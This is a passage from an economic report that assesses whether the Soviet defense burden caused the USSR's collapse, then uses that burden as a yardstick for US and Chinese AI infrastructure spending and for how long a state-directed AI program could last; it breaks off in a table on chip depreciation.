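Even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right, they explain only why Soviet foreign policy changed. Their evidence suggests that Soviet leaders retreated because they feared ruin in ten years' time. The economy was still growing when Gorbachev decided to withdraw, so his decision does not show that arms spending later destroyed it.

### Whether the timing fits

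If the arms race broke the economy, the burden should have risen sharply before the collapse.

| Years | Military spending | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–84 | Arms purchases flat, total spending up about 2% a year | Growth of about 2% a year |
| 1985–87 | Faster growth, about 3% a year | Oil prices collapse; a brief spurt in 1986, then growth of 1.5% |
| 1988 | Up about 3%; Gorbachev announces cuts in December | Growth of 1.5% |
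| 1989 | Arms purchases fall | Strikes; most foreign banks refuse new loans |
| 1990 | Budget cut by 8% | Output begins to collapse |

The Soviet Union did not match Reagan's buildup in the buildup's first years. Soviet spending on aircraft and missiles jumped only after 1985, and Noren leaves open whether the American buildup contributed to the increase. In 1987 and 1988 defense spending grew twice as fast as the economy, but two years at those rates would raise a defense burden of 15 percent by less than half a percentage point.

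Brooks and Wohlforth show a steeper rise because they use current prices, while the CIA's constant-price series stays level. The rising cost of weapons was still a real strain if arms factories were becoming less efficient.

Harrison's main objection to the model is that output collapsed even though Gorbachev chose to cut defense. Gorbachev had lowered his estimate of how much force the country needed, which should have left more for investment and consumption. A defender of the model could answer that the cuts were too small and came too late. Cutting a defense burden of 15 percent of GNP by 8 percent frees only 1.2 percent of GNP, so the order of events does not settle whether the model is right.

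The speed of the collapse is a bigger problem for the model. If capital has the usual one-third share in production and 5 percent of it wears out each year, an economy that stopped investing altogether would lose about 7 percent of its output in four years. Soviet real incomes fell by a third, so a shortage of machines and buildings cannot have been the main reason; existing factories were producing much less.

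### The debate over publishing the budget

Between 1986 and 1989 Soviet officials argued over whether to reveal the true cost of the military, and their arguments show what they thought of the burden. Harrison's Hoover Institution article reconstructs the debate from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior manager in the defense industry who also worked on arms control.

In 1986 Gorbachev was trying to persuade the West that the Soviet Union was not a threat, and the false defense budget made him hard to believe. On November 21 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to make military activity more open. The Politburo asked four officials to work out how: two deputy heads of Gosplan (the state planning agency), a deputy head of the KGB, and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff.

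Six months passed without progress. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the Central Committee secretary for the defense industry, reported that Gosplan considered it "impermissible" to publish the real budget. He suggested constructing a figure that would include the 20 billion rubles the government had already admitted to and would be "not worse", as a share of GNP, than the figures for advanced capitalist countries. Harrison thinks Beliakov meant "not less", because officials feared that an honest figure would be embarrassingly low.

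Kataev believed Akhromeyev was the main opponent of disclosure and recorded the marshal's reasons. Akhromeyev thought nobody would believe that the Soviet military cost so little. Foreigners would decide that the country's claim to equal the United States was a bluff, and Soviet citizens would think their leaders were still deceiving them. To defend the figure, the government would have to publish much more about wages, material costs and what a ruble could buy.

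Akhromeyev also worried that the Soviet Union's good profit from selling weapons at world prices would shrink if customers learned how little the weapons cost to make. He also saw some value in the "myths" about enormous military spending, because they gave Soviet citizens a reason for their low standard of living.

That summer officials drafted a memorandum for seven leaders to sign, including the prime minister, the defense minister and the foreign minister. The seven accepted that the published budget was not credible. They cited the CIA's estimate of 15 to 17 percent of GNP, but repeated Akhromeyev's worry that the true figure was too small for anyone to believe. They proposed to admit that the published budget was incomplete and to promise comparable figures in two to three years, after a price reform.

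The Central Committee agreed on August 6, 1987, and a deputy foreign minister made the admission later that month. The price reform never happened. A parliamentary committee expected real figures by autumn 1989, and Gorbachev announced the total of 77.3 billion rubles that May.

Harrison concludes that none of the officials in this dispute thought the military was crushing the country. Akhromeyev did not believe the military budget was huge, but he wanted people to think it was and to blame it for their poverty. In the abstract of his longer paper on the decision, Harrison writes that we can learn more from the episode about the burdens of secrecy than about "the supposed burdens of military spending."

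#### What the Politburo said in 1988

Gorbachev's adviser Chernyaev (1988), however, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev told the Politburo on November 3, 1988, that the country was spending over twice as much as the United States on military needs. Gorbachev said his new foreign policy would "go to hell" if the public learned this. He complained that the army had the best scientists, the best equipment and reliable supplies. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, warned that without military cuts the government would fail to meet its next five-year plan and could not raise living standards.

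In December Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative, told the Politburo that it would be hard to solve anything in the economy with such a military burden. In the same discussion, which the National Security Archive (1988) has published in translation, Gorbachev saw "some grain of realism" in the Western view that his peace proposals were forced on him, "but only to a degree". He thought it harmful for Americans to believe that Reagan's buildup had changed Soviet policy, because they would then keep building weapons.

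So Akhromeyev feared the true figure would look too small, while Gorbachev feared it would look too large. They may have had different measures in mind. The official Soviet total was far below the American one at the official exchange rate, so "over twice as much" makes sense only as a share of output, and is about right if the Soviet share was 15 percent and the American 6 percent. The shares the government published six months later showed a much smaller gap. Gorbachev was also asking for approval of large troop cuts, which gave him a reason to exaggerate.

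Nobody at these meetings said the state was about to go bankrupt. Ryzhkov and Ligachev complained that military spending was preventing improvement elsewhere. Even Gorbachev's warning in 1986 was about a new round of the arms race rather than existing spending.

#### What the leaders may not have known

Soviet leaders may have underestimated the cost of defense because conscription and subsidies kept the military's own spending below the full cost. A marshal who added up everything the military paid could honestly arrive at 8 percent of GNP when the cost to the country was about 15 percent. Some Western observers suspected that after decades of deception nobody in the Kremlin knew the true total.

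Plans for new weapons could be just as uninformative. An internal Soviet paper published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media criticizes the military for proposing to rearm every branch of its forces without data on the resources required.

Harrison accepts that Soviet leaders "possibly" underestimated the defense burden, so Akhromeyev's lack of concern is weak evidence that it was light. But hidden costs don't support the bankruptcy claim either, because the full burden had been close to 15 percent for many years. The seven leaders had also seen the CIA's estimate, so at least some of them knew that outsiders thought the cost was twice as high.

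### Gorbachev's cuts and the arms factories

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft. The next month he promised to reduce the military budget by 14.2 percent. The Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA and the DIA doubted the announced measures would be enough, because the troop cuts, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the treaty on medium-range missiles would together provide less than half of the promised saving. The government would probably have to cut weapons research as well.

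Sending Soviet soldiers home saved the state little in pay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending*, conscripts earned the equivalent of about $12 a month, so paying half a million of them cost only about $72 million a year. The country could gain much more from their work as civilians, if there were useful jobs for them. By December 1989, 256,000 troops had left.

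The government had started using the arms industry for civilian work before these cuts. By early 1988, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it was using arms plants to help make goods from industrial robots to tractors, and it was moving some of their best managers to civilian posts. Military leaders went along with this because they expected to benefit eventually. Future weapons would depend on computers, lasers and telecommunications, and the Soviet Union was behind in all of them.

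The larger switch to consumer goods came suddenly, in the middle of a five-year plan. Noren reports that factories were not equipped to change so quickly and that production fell, especially in machine building. The loss of weapons mattered little, but the government ran the switch as a campaign, with state orders and tighter central planning, even though its reforms were supposed to give factories more independence. It also hurried to limit investment, leaving the energy industry with too little. Within a year or two this was reducing energy output, domestic supplies and export earnings.

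An arms plant that already made televisions could make more of them if it got more parts, but one that made only weapons first needed new designs, tools and suppliers. The state also could not give every consumer product the priority it had given to tanks.

Because the government acted so abruptly, the results are weak evidence of what a gradual reduction over ten years would have achieved. But they suggest that even a state that owns all the factories cannot turn weapons spending into consumer goods within a year or two.

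### Oil, alcohol and the loss of control

In *The Soviet Collapse* (2007), Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in the early 1990s, explains the end of the Soviet Union mainly through grain and oil. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, state grain purchases from Soviet farms stayed at about 65 million tons a year while the urban population grew by 80 million. The country imported the grain it lacked and paid for it largely with oil.

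On September 13, 1985, Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop protecting the price of oil. Saudi production quadrupled in six months and prices collapsed. Gaidar estimates that the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year. *USSR*, a May 1986 CIA paper on the shortage of foreign currency, predicted that Soviet imports could fall back to the level of the mid-1970s.

Gorbachev's campaign against drinking, which began in 1985, also reduced state revenue. Miller (2014) estimates that alcohol tax revenue fell by 15 billion rubles in the first year, roughly as much as the state lost from cheaper oil. Together these losses came to about 3 percent of GNP. If the CIA and DIA were right about its level and growth, annual military spending rose by something like 10 billion rubles in the three years to 1988, a significant increase but much less than the lost revenue. Subsidies used more money and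 had done so for longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, agricultural subsidies alone took 15 percent of the state budget, about the same share as the defense total that Gorbachev announced in 1989.

Gorbachev also had bad luck. Noren cites an estimate that poor weather cost Soviet farms 30 billion rubles between 1984 and 1987, or 6 percent of their production. The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in 1986 and the Armenian earthquake in 1988.

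Despite all this, the government at first planned to increase investment sharply, including 80 percent more for machine building by 1990. Noren considers this neglect of consumers a serious mistake. The budget deficit widened, and the state covered almost all of it by creating money. Wages rose faster than the supply of goods, so for most households the extra pay led to longer queues.

The government borrowed abroad from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 it tried to arrange a large loan from 300 banks, but only five were willing. It then had to ask Western governments, which would not have lent money to a state using force to hold on to Eastern Europe. In November 1991 the Soviet foreign trade bank told the leadership that the state had no money left.

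By then the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy because it had run out of foreign currency, but it paid for most of its military in rubles. A smaller military would have left more metal and fuel to export, but the rubles saved could not have bought foreign grain, and weapons were among the few manufactured goods the country exported at a profit.

Gaidar writes that the leadership never seriously considered radical cuts to the military-industrial complex, because so many cities depended on it. This may be true of the first years after oil prices fell. By the end of 1988, though, the Politburo had approved substantial cuts.

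#### Why output fell so fast

Noren blames partial reform for much of the large fall in output from existing factories, which debt and shortages do not fully explain. Enterprises stopped relying on central plans before markets had developed to replace them. In 1991 the republics refused to support the union budget, and republican and local governments restricted shipments of food and industrial supplies to protect their own citizens. Factories and workers turned to barter because the ruble had lost its value.

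Noren calls the breakup of the country the final blow. Harrison doubts that the loss of trade between republics was the main cause, because there is very little evidence that output fell more in the small republics, which depended heavily on trade, than in Russia.

Harrison explains the collapse as a failure of coercion. In his model, the state gets high output by monitoring managers and workers, rewarding success and punishing failure. This is expensive and works only while people expect the state to carry out its threats. Once they stop expecting that, they can do better by working less and stealing more, and output can fall suddenly from a level that had seemed stable. Harrison thinks the strikes of 1989 triggered the change. His explanation fits the speed of the collapse better than a shortage of capital does, although the growing deficit and confusion over reform could have produced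 some of the same effects.

The defense burden may have contributed to the strikes by keeping living standards low. But it had kept them low for decades without provoking a similar movement, and the CIA and DIA estimated that consumption per person was still growing by about 1.5 percent in 1988. Shortages had spread because people had more money to spend than there were goods to buy, and greater freedom of expression let them complain openly.

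Military spending therefore probably did not cause the collapse. It may have hastened the collapse slightly, because Gorbachev let the military budget grow faster while revenue was falling and then disrupted many factories by cutting it hastily. Its clearest effect was to limit the government's choices. With about 15 percent of output going to defense and far more to investment, the government had little to spare for consumers when oil revenue fell, and it could not move soldiers and arms factories into useful civilian work fast enough to make up the shortfall.

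## How large an AI program the Soviet share would pay for today

If the United States spent 15 percent of its output on AI, the share the Soviet Union spent on its military, it would spend almost $5 trillion a year. That is about six times what the largest American technology companies are investing in 2026. But much of the Soviet money went on soldiers' pay, food and upkeep. If only the Soviet share for weapons and research is counted, the equivalent American AI budget would be roughly two to five times present spending. China invests far less in AI, so the same shares would require a much larger increase there.

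### What the United States is spending

Most American AI investment comes from five companies that run enormous networks of data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers. Their financial reports include capital expenditure, the money they spend on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

The companies' October guidance for 2026 totals $720 to $740 billion, excluding Oracle (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). This is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the 2026 total for hyperscalers at $777 billion, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects more than $800 billion for all five companies.

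American GDP was running at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (JEC Republicans, 2026). The revised growth rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) would add only about $50 billion, so $800 billion is 2.4 percent of GDP with or without the revision. According to Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), the share was 0.3 percent in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025, and forecasters expect about 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029.

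The $800 billion only approximates AI spending. It includes some other spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses. In the third quarter, cloud computing accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure, or 65 percent. If that share holds for the whole year, about $77 billion of Amazon's planned $220 billion will not go to data centers. Some of the cloud spending also supports ordinary websites and databases. The total includes data centers outside the United States as well, because the companies report worldwide spending.

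In other respects the figure is too low, because it leaves out AI developers' salaries and electricity bills, as well as data centers that the hyperscalers rent from other investors. Meta, for instance, is paying only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they are running. The other $33 billion or so will not appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

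Van Nieuwerburgh tries to estimate the cost of the whole buildout, whoever pays for it. A data center campus that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment. In the paper's central scenario, the United States completes 183 gigawatts between 2025 and 2032, which comes to $7.5 trillion at that price. Work on projects that open after 2032 brings the total to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. This projection has already changed considerably. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP.

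Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that AI investment adds less to GDP than its size suggests, because much of it buys imported goods. American AI spending of 2.4 percent of GDP therefore uses less than 2.4 percent of American output, although the United States still has to pay for the imports by exporting more or borrowing. The Soviet Union made nearly all of its own weapons, so a burden of 15 percent meant that about 15 percent of its output went to the military.

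### What China is spending

Chinese figures are less certain and less recent. In June 2025, analysts at Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year. They expected the government to supply about 400 billion yuan and the big internet companies about 170 billion ($24 billion). The remaining 30 to 130 billion would come from other sources.

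China's GDP in 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan, or $20 trillion at 7 yuan to the dollar. The forecast AI investment is therefore a little under half a percent of GDP, and the state's part is about 0.3 percent. Even if the total doubled in 2026, it would be below 1 percent.

The state's part is the hardest to estimate, because Chinese governments often announce a fund's size without saying how quickly it will spend the money. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan and a term of 15 years. That is 23 billion yuan a year if the managers invest it evenly over the term, but 69 billion a year if they invest it all within five years. The fund also supports chips that have little to do with AI.

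Local governments add their own money and give data centers cheap land, loans and electricity that don't appear in any AI budget. State-owned telephone companies also build data centers, and an analyst can reasonably count this spending as either government or business. Soviet arms subsidies made military spending similarly hard to measure.

If the true state contribution was between half and twice the forecast, or 200 to 800 billion yuan, and other investors spent about 250 billion, total AI investment would be between 0.3 and 0.75 percent of GDP. Even the top of that range is far below the American share.

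### The whole Soviet share

The table applies the low, middle and high estimates of the Soviet burden to the American and Chinese economies. It uses $800 billion for present AI spending in the United States and 650 billion yuan for China.

| Share of GDP | United States, per year | Multiple of present spending | China, per year | Multiple of present spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2.6 trillion | 3.3 | 11.2 trillion yuan | 17 |
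| 15% | $5.0 trillion | 6.2 | 21.0 trillion yuan | 32 |
| 25% | $8.3 trillion | 10.3 | 35.0 trillion yuan | 54 |

The middle row is the one to use. The 8 percent comes from subsidized arms prices, and the evidence for 25 percent is weak.

If the American total is closer to 3.63 percent of GDP, or $1.2 trillion a year, then 15 percent of GDP is about four times present spending instead of six. China's present spending is uncertain, and the multiple depends heavily on it. The multiple would be about 50 times if China now spends 0.3 percent of GDP, and 20 times if it spends 0.75 percent.

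In dollars, 15 percent of Chinese GDP is about $3 trillion, three-fifths of the American sum. That money would buy more construction in China than in the United States, because labor and concrete are cheaper there. It would not buy more of the chips that China has to import at world prices, and chips and other equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data center.

The comparison is also between private investment and a state's military budget. American companies are spending their own and their lenders' money because they expect customers to pay for the results. A government that wanted to bring AI spending to 15 percent of GDP could count the companies' 2.4 percent toward the total, but it would have to get the other 12.6 percent through taxes, borrowing or orders to industry.

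#### What the money would build

At $41 billion per gigawatt, $5 trillion would pay for about 120 gigawatts of AI data centers in one year. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh put the capacity of all American data centers at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction. The March draft equates the electricity use of a 200-megawatt campus with that of 150,000 to 200,000 homes, so 120 gigawatts would use as much electricity as 90 to 120 million homes.

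No country could add 120 gigawatts in a year. Long before it reached that total, an attempt would drive up the prices of chips and transformers and the wages of electricians, and much of the extra money would go to those increases. Soviet construction and defense budgets could face the same problem when prices were flexible.

A state might also pay less than companies do now, because the price of an advanced chip includes a large profit for its designer. If half the price of the computing equipment is profit and the state makes the equipment itself at cost, a gigawatt would cost a third less, about $27 billion, because equipment is two-thirds of the total. At that price, $5 trillion would buy roughly 180 gigawatts. This assumes that a state producer would be as efficient as the private one, but the Soviet chip industry was less efficient.

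### The technology part of the burden

An AI program needs far fewer people than an army and has no conscripts to feed or veterans' pensions to pay. Soviet spending on weapons and research is therefore a fairer benchmark than total Soviet defense spending.

In Harrison's breakdown of the official figures for 1989, weapons and research together came to 49.5 billion rubles, which was 64 percent of defense spending and 5.4 percent of GNP.

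This is probably too low for the comparison, because it leaves out the Soviet arms subsidies, while American companies pay full market price for their chips. There are two ways to add the subsidies.

One approach is to count only procurement and research, which the CIA put at about two-fifths and one-fifth of defense spending. Three-fifths of a 15 percent burden is 9 percent of GNP. Harrison's Hoover Institution article gives the CIA's range for defense spending in 1989, and three-fifths of that range is 78 to 96 billion rubles, or 8.4 to 10.4 percent of GNP.

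The other way is to add the subsidies directly. By Steinberg's figures, the subsidies hid 44.7 billion rubles of weapons costs in 1988. Adding this to the official 1989 figures raises total defense spending from 77.3 to 122.0 billion rubles and the technology part from 49.5 to 94.2 billion. GNP at factor cost was about 837 billion.

The total burden is then 14.6 percent, close to the CIA's figure, but technology makes up 77 percent of it, or 11.3 percent of GNP. At established prices the technology part would be 10.2 percent. The calculation combines figures from two years and depends on one scholar's estimate of the subsidies, so it is less reliable than the 9 percent figure.

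| Basis | Technology part, share of GNP | United States, per year | Multiple of $800 billion | China, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures, 1989 | 5.4% | $1.8 trillion | 2.2 | 7.5 trillion yuan |
| CIA proportions, 15% burden | 9% | $3.0 trillion | 3.7 | 12.6 trillion yuan |
| Official figures plus Steinberg's subsidies | 11.3% | $3.7 trillion | 4.6 | 15.8 trillion yuan |

For China, even the lowest row is nearly 12 times the 650 billion yuan forecast for 2025, and the middle row is 19 times that forecast.

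American AI spending is much closer to the Soviet defense burden than the headline share suggests, and closer still when similar categories are compared. Capital expenditure covers equipment and buildings but not researchers' pay, so its nearest Soviet counterpart is procurement, which was 3.8 percent of GNP in the official figures and about 6 percent by the CIA's proportions. American hyperscalers' capital expenditure is now at 2.4 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average of 3.63 percent for 2025 to 2032 would nearly equal the official Soviet procurement share and would be three-fifths of the CIA-based one.

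So the United States may already be on its way to spending a share of its economy on AI equipment comparable to the lower estimate of what the Soviet Union spent on tanks, missiles, ships and aircraft combined. Military construction, which took 0.4 percent of GNP in 1989, would raise the Soviet share slightly, but some of that money went on housing and airfields that have no equivalent in an AI program.

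The Soviet military bought guidance computers, but a large part of its procurement was ordinary goods such as trucks, ammunition and spare parts. AI spending is similarly mixed, since about a third of the cost of a data center campus goes to the building and its power supply. In both cases, the share spent on the most advanced technology is smaller than these percentages.

### Yardsticks that other writers have used

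Economists usually compare the AI buildout with earlier civilian booms. Van Nieuwerburgh finds it larger relative to GDP than the American investment booms in canals, railroads, electricity, highways and telecommunications. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives two of the revised figures, 2.24 percent of GDP a year for railroads from 1870 to 1890 and 1.10 percent for telecommunications from 1996 to 2003. Van Nieuwerburgh has since cautioned that the historical estimates are calculated on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock.

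Slok compares peaks instead of averages. Telecommunications investment peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000 and housing investment at 6.6 percent in 2005, so by this measure AI is still well short of the largest recent American boom. The housing figure is also a useful check on the Soviet one, because it shows that a market economy invested a larger share of GDP in one kind of asset than the official Soviet share for technology, though only briefly and just before a crash.

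Military comparisons have mostly been in dollars. The Council on Competitiveness, an American business and research group, used an estimate of just over $600 billion for hyperscaler investment in 2026. It calculated that this was more than the combined military spending of Germany, France, Britain, Japan, Italy and Canada, and about two-thirds of annual US defense spending, which implies a US defense budget of around $900 billion. Investment is now expected to exceed $800 billion, or closer to nine-tenths of that budget. Dollar comparisons show how large the companies have become, but they don't measure the burden on a country.

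Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer to using military shares of GDP in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP, was less outlandish than it sounded. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at only about 0.4 percent of GDP, but the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of GDP during the Second World War.

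Vanguard's consensus figure of $1.1 trillion for 2027 supports the forecast. The wartime comparison is less exact, because the borrowing of 60 percent of GDP accumulated over several years and is not an annual share. It also paid for a war that everyone expected to end. Apollo and the Manhattan Project were single projects, and the hyperscalers' AI spending, at 2.4 percent, is already six times the share that either reached at its peak.

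None of these writers uses the Soviet burden, and the conversions in the tables above are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. The Soviet figure is useful because it describes one government's spending over several decades, unlike figures from a building boom or a world war. But it covers all Soviet military spending, while an American AI program would come on top of an existing defense budget. That budget is about $900 billion, or 2.7 percent of GDP. Adding the hyperscalers' investment brings the total to just over 5 percent, about a third of the Soviet burden. If AI alone took 15 percent and defense spending kept its current share, the total would be nearly 18 percent.

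## How long a state-directed economy could keep up an AI program

The Soviet Union kept its defense burden near 15 percent for thirty years, and military spending probably did not cause its collapse. China is the closest present-day example of a state that might attempt something similar with AI. Its government has made AI a national priority, owns the largest banks and can steer credit toward the industries it favors. But China is far from a command economy, and a stock of AI chips is very different from a stock of tanks.

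### What the Chinese state pays for and what it leaves to companies

China's current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. In the English translation, Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. It commits to much less on data centers. It will promote "market-oriented" construction, encourage public agencies to buy or lease computing services, and study whether to build very large AI clusters. Soviet planners would have given ministries output targets, but Paul Triolo describes Chinese five-year plans as high-level guidance in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of specialists' comments on the plan.

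Companies will make most of the investment. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the country's computing network over five years, according to 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). That is 800 billion yuan a year, or about 0.6 percent of 2025 GDP.

Some of these companies belong to the state. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found that the state telephone carriers own a third of national capacity. The largest user is ByteDance, the private company that runs the chatbot Doubao. It occupies about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of it.

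The state often acts as an investor in chip-making. *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026) reports that the state insurer China Life is putting 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan chip fund. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* describes a 3.91 billion yuan fund that combines money from a memory-chip maker, the Shanghai government and Alibaba. The national chip fund has also become the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, the country's main contract chipmaker, according to Cao (2026) in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*. The two new funds are tiny next to 4 trillion yuan, but they show how the state steers savings into projects that private investors might abandon.

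Chinese officials influence which companies get money, and the companies buy their own steel and electricity and hire their own staff. A civilian factory that loses a supplier to a data center can look for another supplier. Soviet factories usually couldn't, and some of the damage from military priority came from plants standing idle because they lacked one part. Markets should make a given burden less harmful in China, which would let the country sustain it for longer. This advantage would shrink if the state enlarged the program by giving it first claim on materials.

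### The case that it could last for decades

A government that moved slowly could reach the Soviet share without making households poorer. If AI's share of GDP rises from 0.5 to 15 percent over ten years while the economy grows 4 percent a year, everything else the country produces still grows 2.4 percent a year. If the economy grows only 2 percent a year, the rest grows 0.4 percent a year. Once AI's share stops rising, the rest of the economy can again grow as fast as GDP.

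China also has unusually high investment that it could redirect, at about 40 percent of GDP, roughly the same share as household consumption. Redirecting three-eighths of that investment would provide 15 percent of GDP for AI without reducing consumption. The effect on growth would depend on what the country stopped building, since giving up unwanted apartments would hurt growth less than giving up power plants. Ferrario (2026) reports in *Chine. Des centres de données vides* that investment in factories and infrastructure is already falling while data center investment keeps growing.

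Chinese industry also suffers from weak demand, whereas the Soviet economy was always short of goods. Orders for data centers can employ builders and equipment makers who would otherwise have too little work. The planning agency's spokesman presented the computing network partly as a way to expand domestic demand. This spare capacity makes a moderate program easier to sustain, but a program of 15 percent of GDP would soon use it up.

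Foreign banks had power over the Soviet Union by 1989 because it needed their loans to pay for imports. China, by contrast, had a trade surplus of more than $1 trillion in 2025. Most of its debt is domestic and in yuan, and much of it is owed to state-owned banks.

Local governments are the weaker debtors. *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, warns that heavily indebted local financing companies bear much of the cost of new computing centers. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* reports that Guizhou, which hosts some of the country's biggest data centers, is one of the most indebted provinces. But the central government can keep such borrowers going, and in November 2024 it approved about 10 trillion yuan to refinance local governments' hidden debts.

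Ferrario argues that Chinese banks lend according to political priorities, that debts from earlier building booms keep growing, and that households and small firms bear most of the losses. If so, Chinese households get what is left after the state funds its priorities, as Soviet households did, though the burden reaches them through the financial system rather than through lines for goods. This arrangement could continue for a long time because no single lender can stop it.

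Voters cannot force China's government to cut AI spending. Harrison, in his 2017 paper on Soviet secrecy, cites research showing that communist regimes have lasted much longer than other authoritarian ones. Shareholders have more power over the private part of the program. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested $20 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. If investors lost patience, the state would have to replace their money or accept a smaller program.

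### The case that it would decay

#### Officials who count racks

According to Harrison, Soviet leaders didn't know what their own military cost. Secrecy also used up officials' time. In the files of the Lithuanian KGB from 1954 to 1982, at least a third of the paperwork tracked other secret paperwork. Harrison also examined 88 cases in which managers had falsified their plan results, often at a cost of millions of rubles. Many of them received only a reprimand or a transfer.

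Chinese local officials have similar reasons to build things that look good in a report. According to 虎嗅网, their superiors judge them on money invested, racks installed and nominal computing power. A company, by contrast, cares how many hours its chips run and what each answer costs. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centers in operation and nearly 400 under construction or planned. At one site in the west, a new hall for 100,000 domestic chips was less than a fifth full.

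The common claim that 70 percent of Chinese AI computing capacity stands idle misreads the figures. A state research institute found that customers used about 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 percent. The implied figure of 30 percent in use comes partly from a Tencent Cloud executive, whose calculation appears in *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another commentary on Huxiu. He estimated that chips are busy half the time and then deliver 60 percent of their rated performance. On his numbers, half the capacity is idle, and the rest of the shortfall comes from chips running slowly.

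In *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, 郭 (2026) contrasts the Chinese figure of 36.8 percent use with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centers. The two numbers measure different things, since a company can rent every rack in a building and still leave its chips idle at night. The Chinese figure is still poor, because at 36.8 percent use each useful chip-hour costs about 2.7 times as much as at full use, not counting any savings on electricity.

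Much of the waste comes from installing chips that few customers want and building data centers where demand is low. 郭 reports that western China has 32.6 percent of the country's AI computing capacity but only about 11 percent of the demand. Centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are full, while those with lesser brands are mostly idle. A data center executive said at a November 2026 conference that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

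Unlike the Soviet defense budget, these figures are public, and Beijing has reacted to them. The planning agency's spokesman warned in July against everyone rushing to build at once. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's collection, reads the five-year plan as an attempt to take siting decisions back from local officials. But 虎嗅网 points out that building continued long after the low utilization was known. Poor information should therefore shorten a Chinese program less than a Soviet one, but bad incentives could do nearly as much harm.

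#### Talent and civilian benefits

Secrecy also affected who could work on important projects. In Soviet Lithuania the KGB rejected about 7 percent of the people managers proposed for security clearance. In the local records Harrison examined, the evidence against people usually concerned their family or events decades earlier. He thinks the damage was limited because the Soviet economy needed hardworking people with basic training more than exceptional ones. A frontier AI program depends on a small number of exceptional researchers, so the same screening would harm it more.

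China's leading AI companies can hire whom they like, and the government wants to give them more candidates. The five-year plan calls for more university places at institutions working on major technology projects and a visa system for skilled foreigners, but these plans don't show how many good researchers a much larger program could find. Chinese researchers can also leave the country far more easily than Soviet ones could. If the state took over the companies and classified their work, a shortage of talent would probably shorten the program considerably.

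Weak civilian benefits are a smaller problem for China's AI program than they were for the Soviet military, because the Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farming under its "AI+" initiative. The benefits may still come slowly. Ben Murphy, in DigiChina's collection, notes that universities and state institutes make more of China's scientific breakthroughs than companies do, and that companies have trouble putting them to use. Chinese state bodies have also preferred to run their own computers, so cloud utilization is about 28 percent in China, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, according to Schaefer.

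Slower growth is the more certain danger. China's official growth rate has halved since the 2000s, to about 5 percent. As calculated earlier, a country growing by 2 percent has almost none of its added output left for other purposes while it builds up to a Soviet-sized program.

### Chips that lose their value within years

A tank can stay in service for decades, but an AI chip becomes obsolete within a few years. If a state spends the same amount on chips each year, its stock grows only until it starts retiring the first ones. After that, new chips only replace old ones, and the stock stays equal to annual spending multiplied by the service life of a chip.

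The table assumes spending of 100 billion yuan a year and values everything in use at its purchase price.

| Years of spending | Chips with a four-year life | Chips with a six-year life | Weapons with a twenty-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion |
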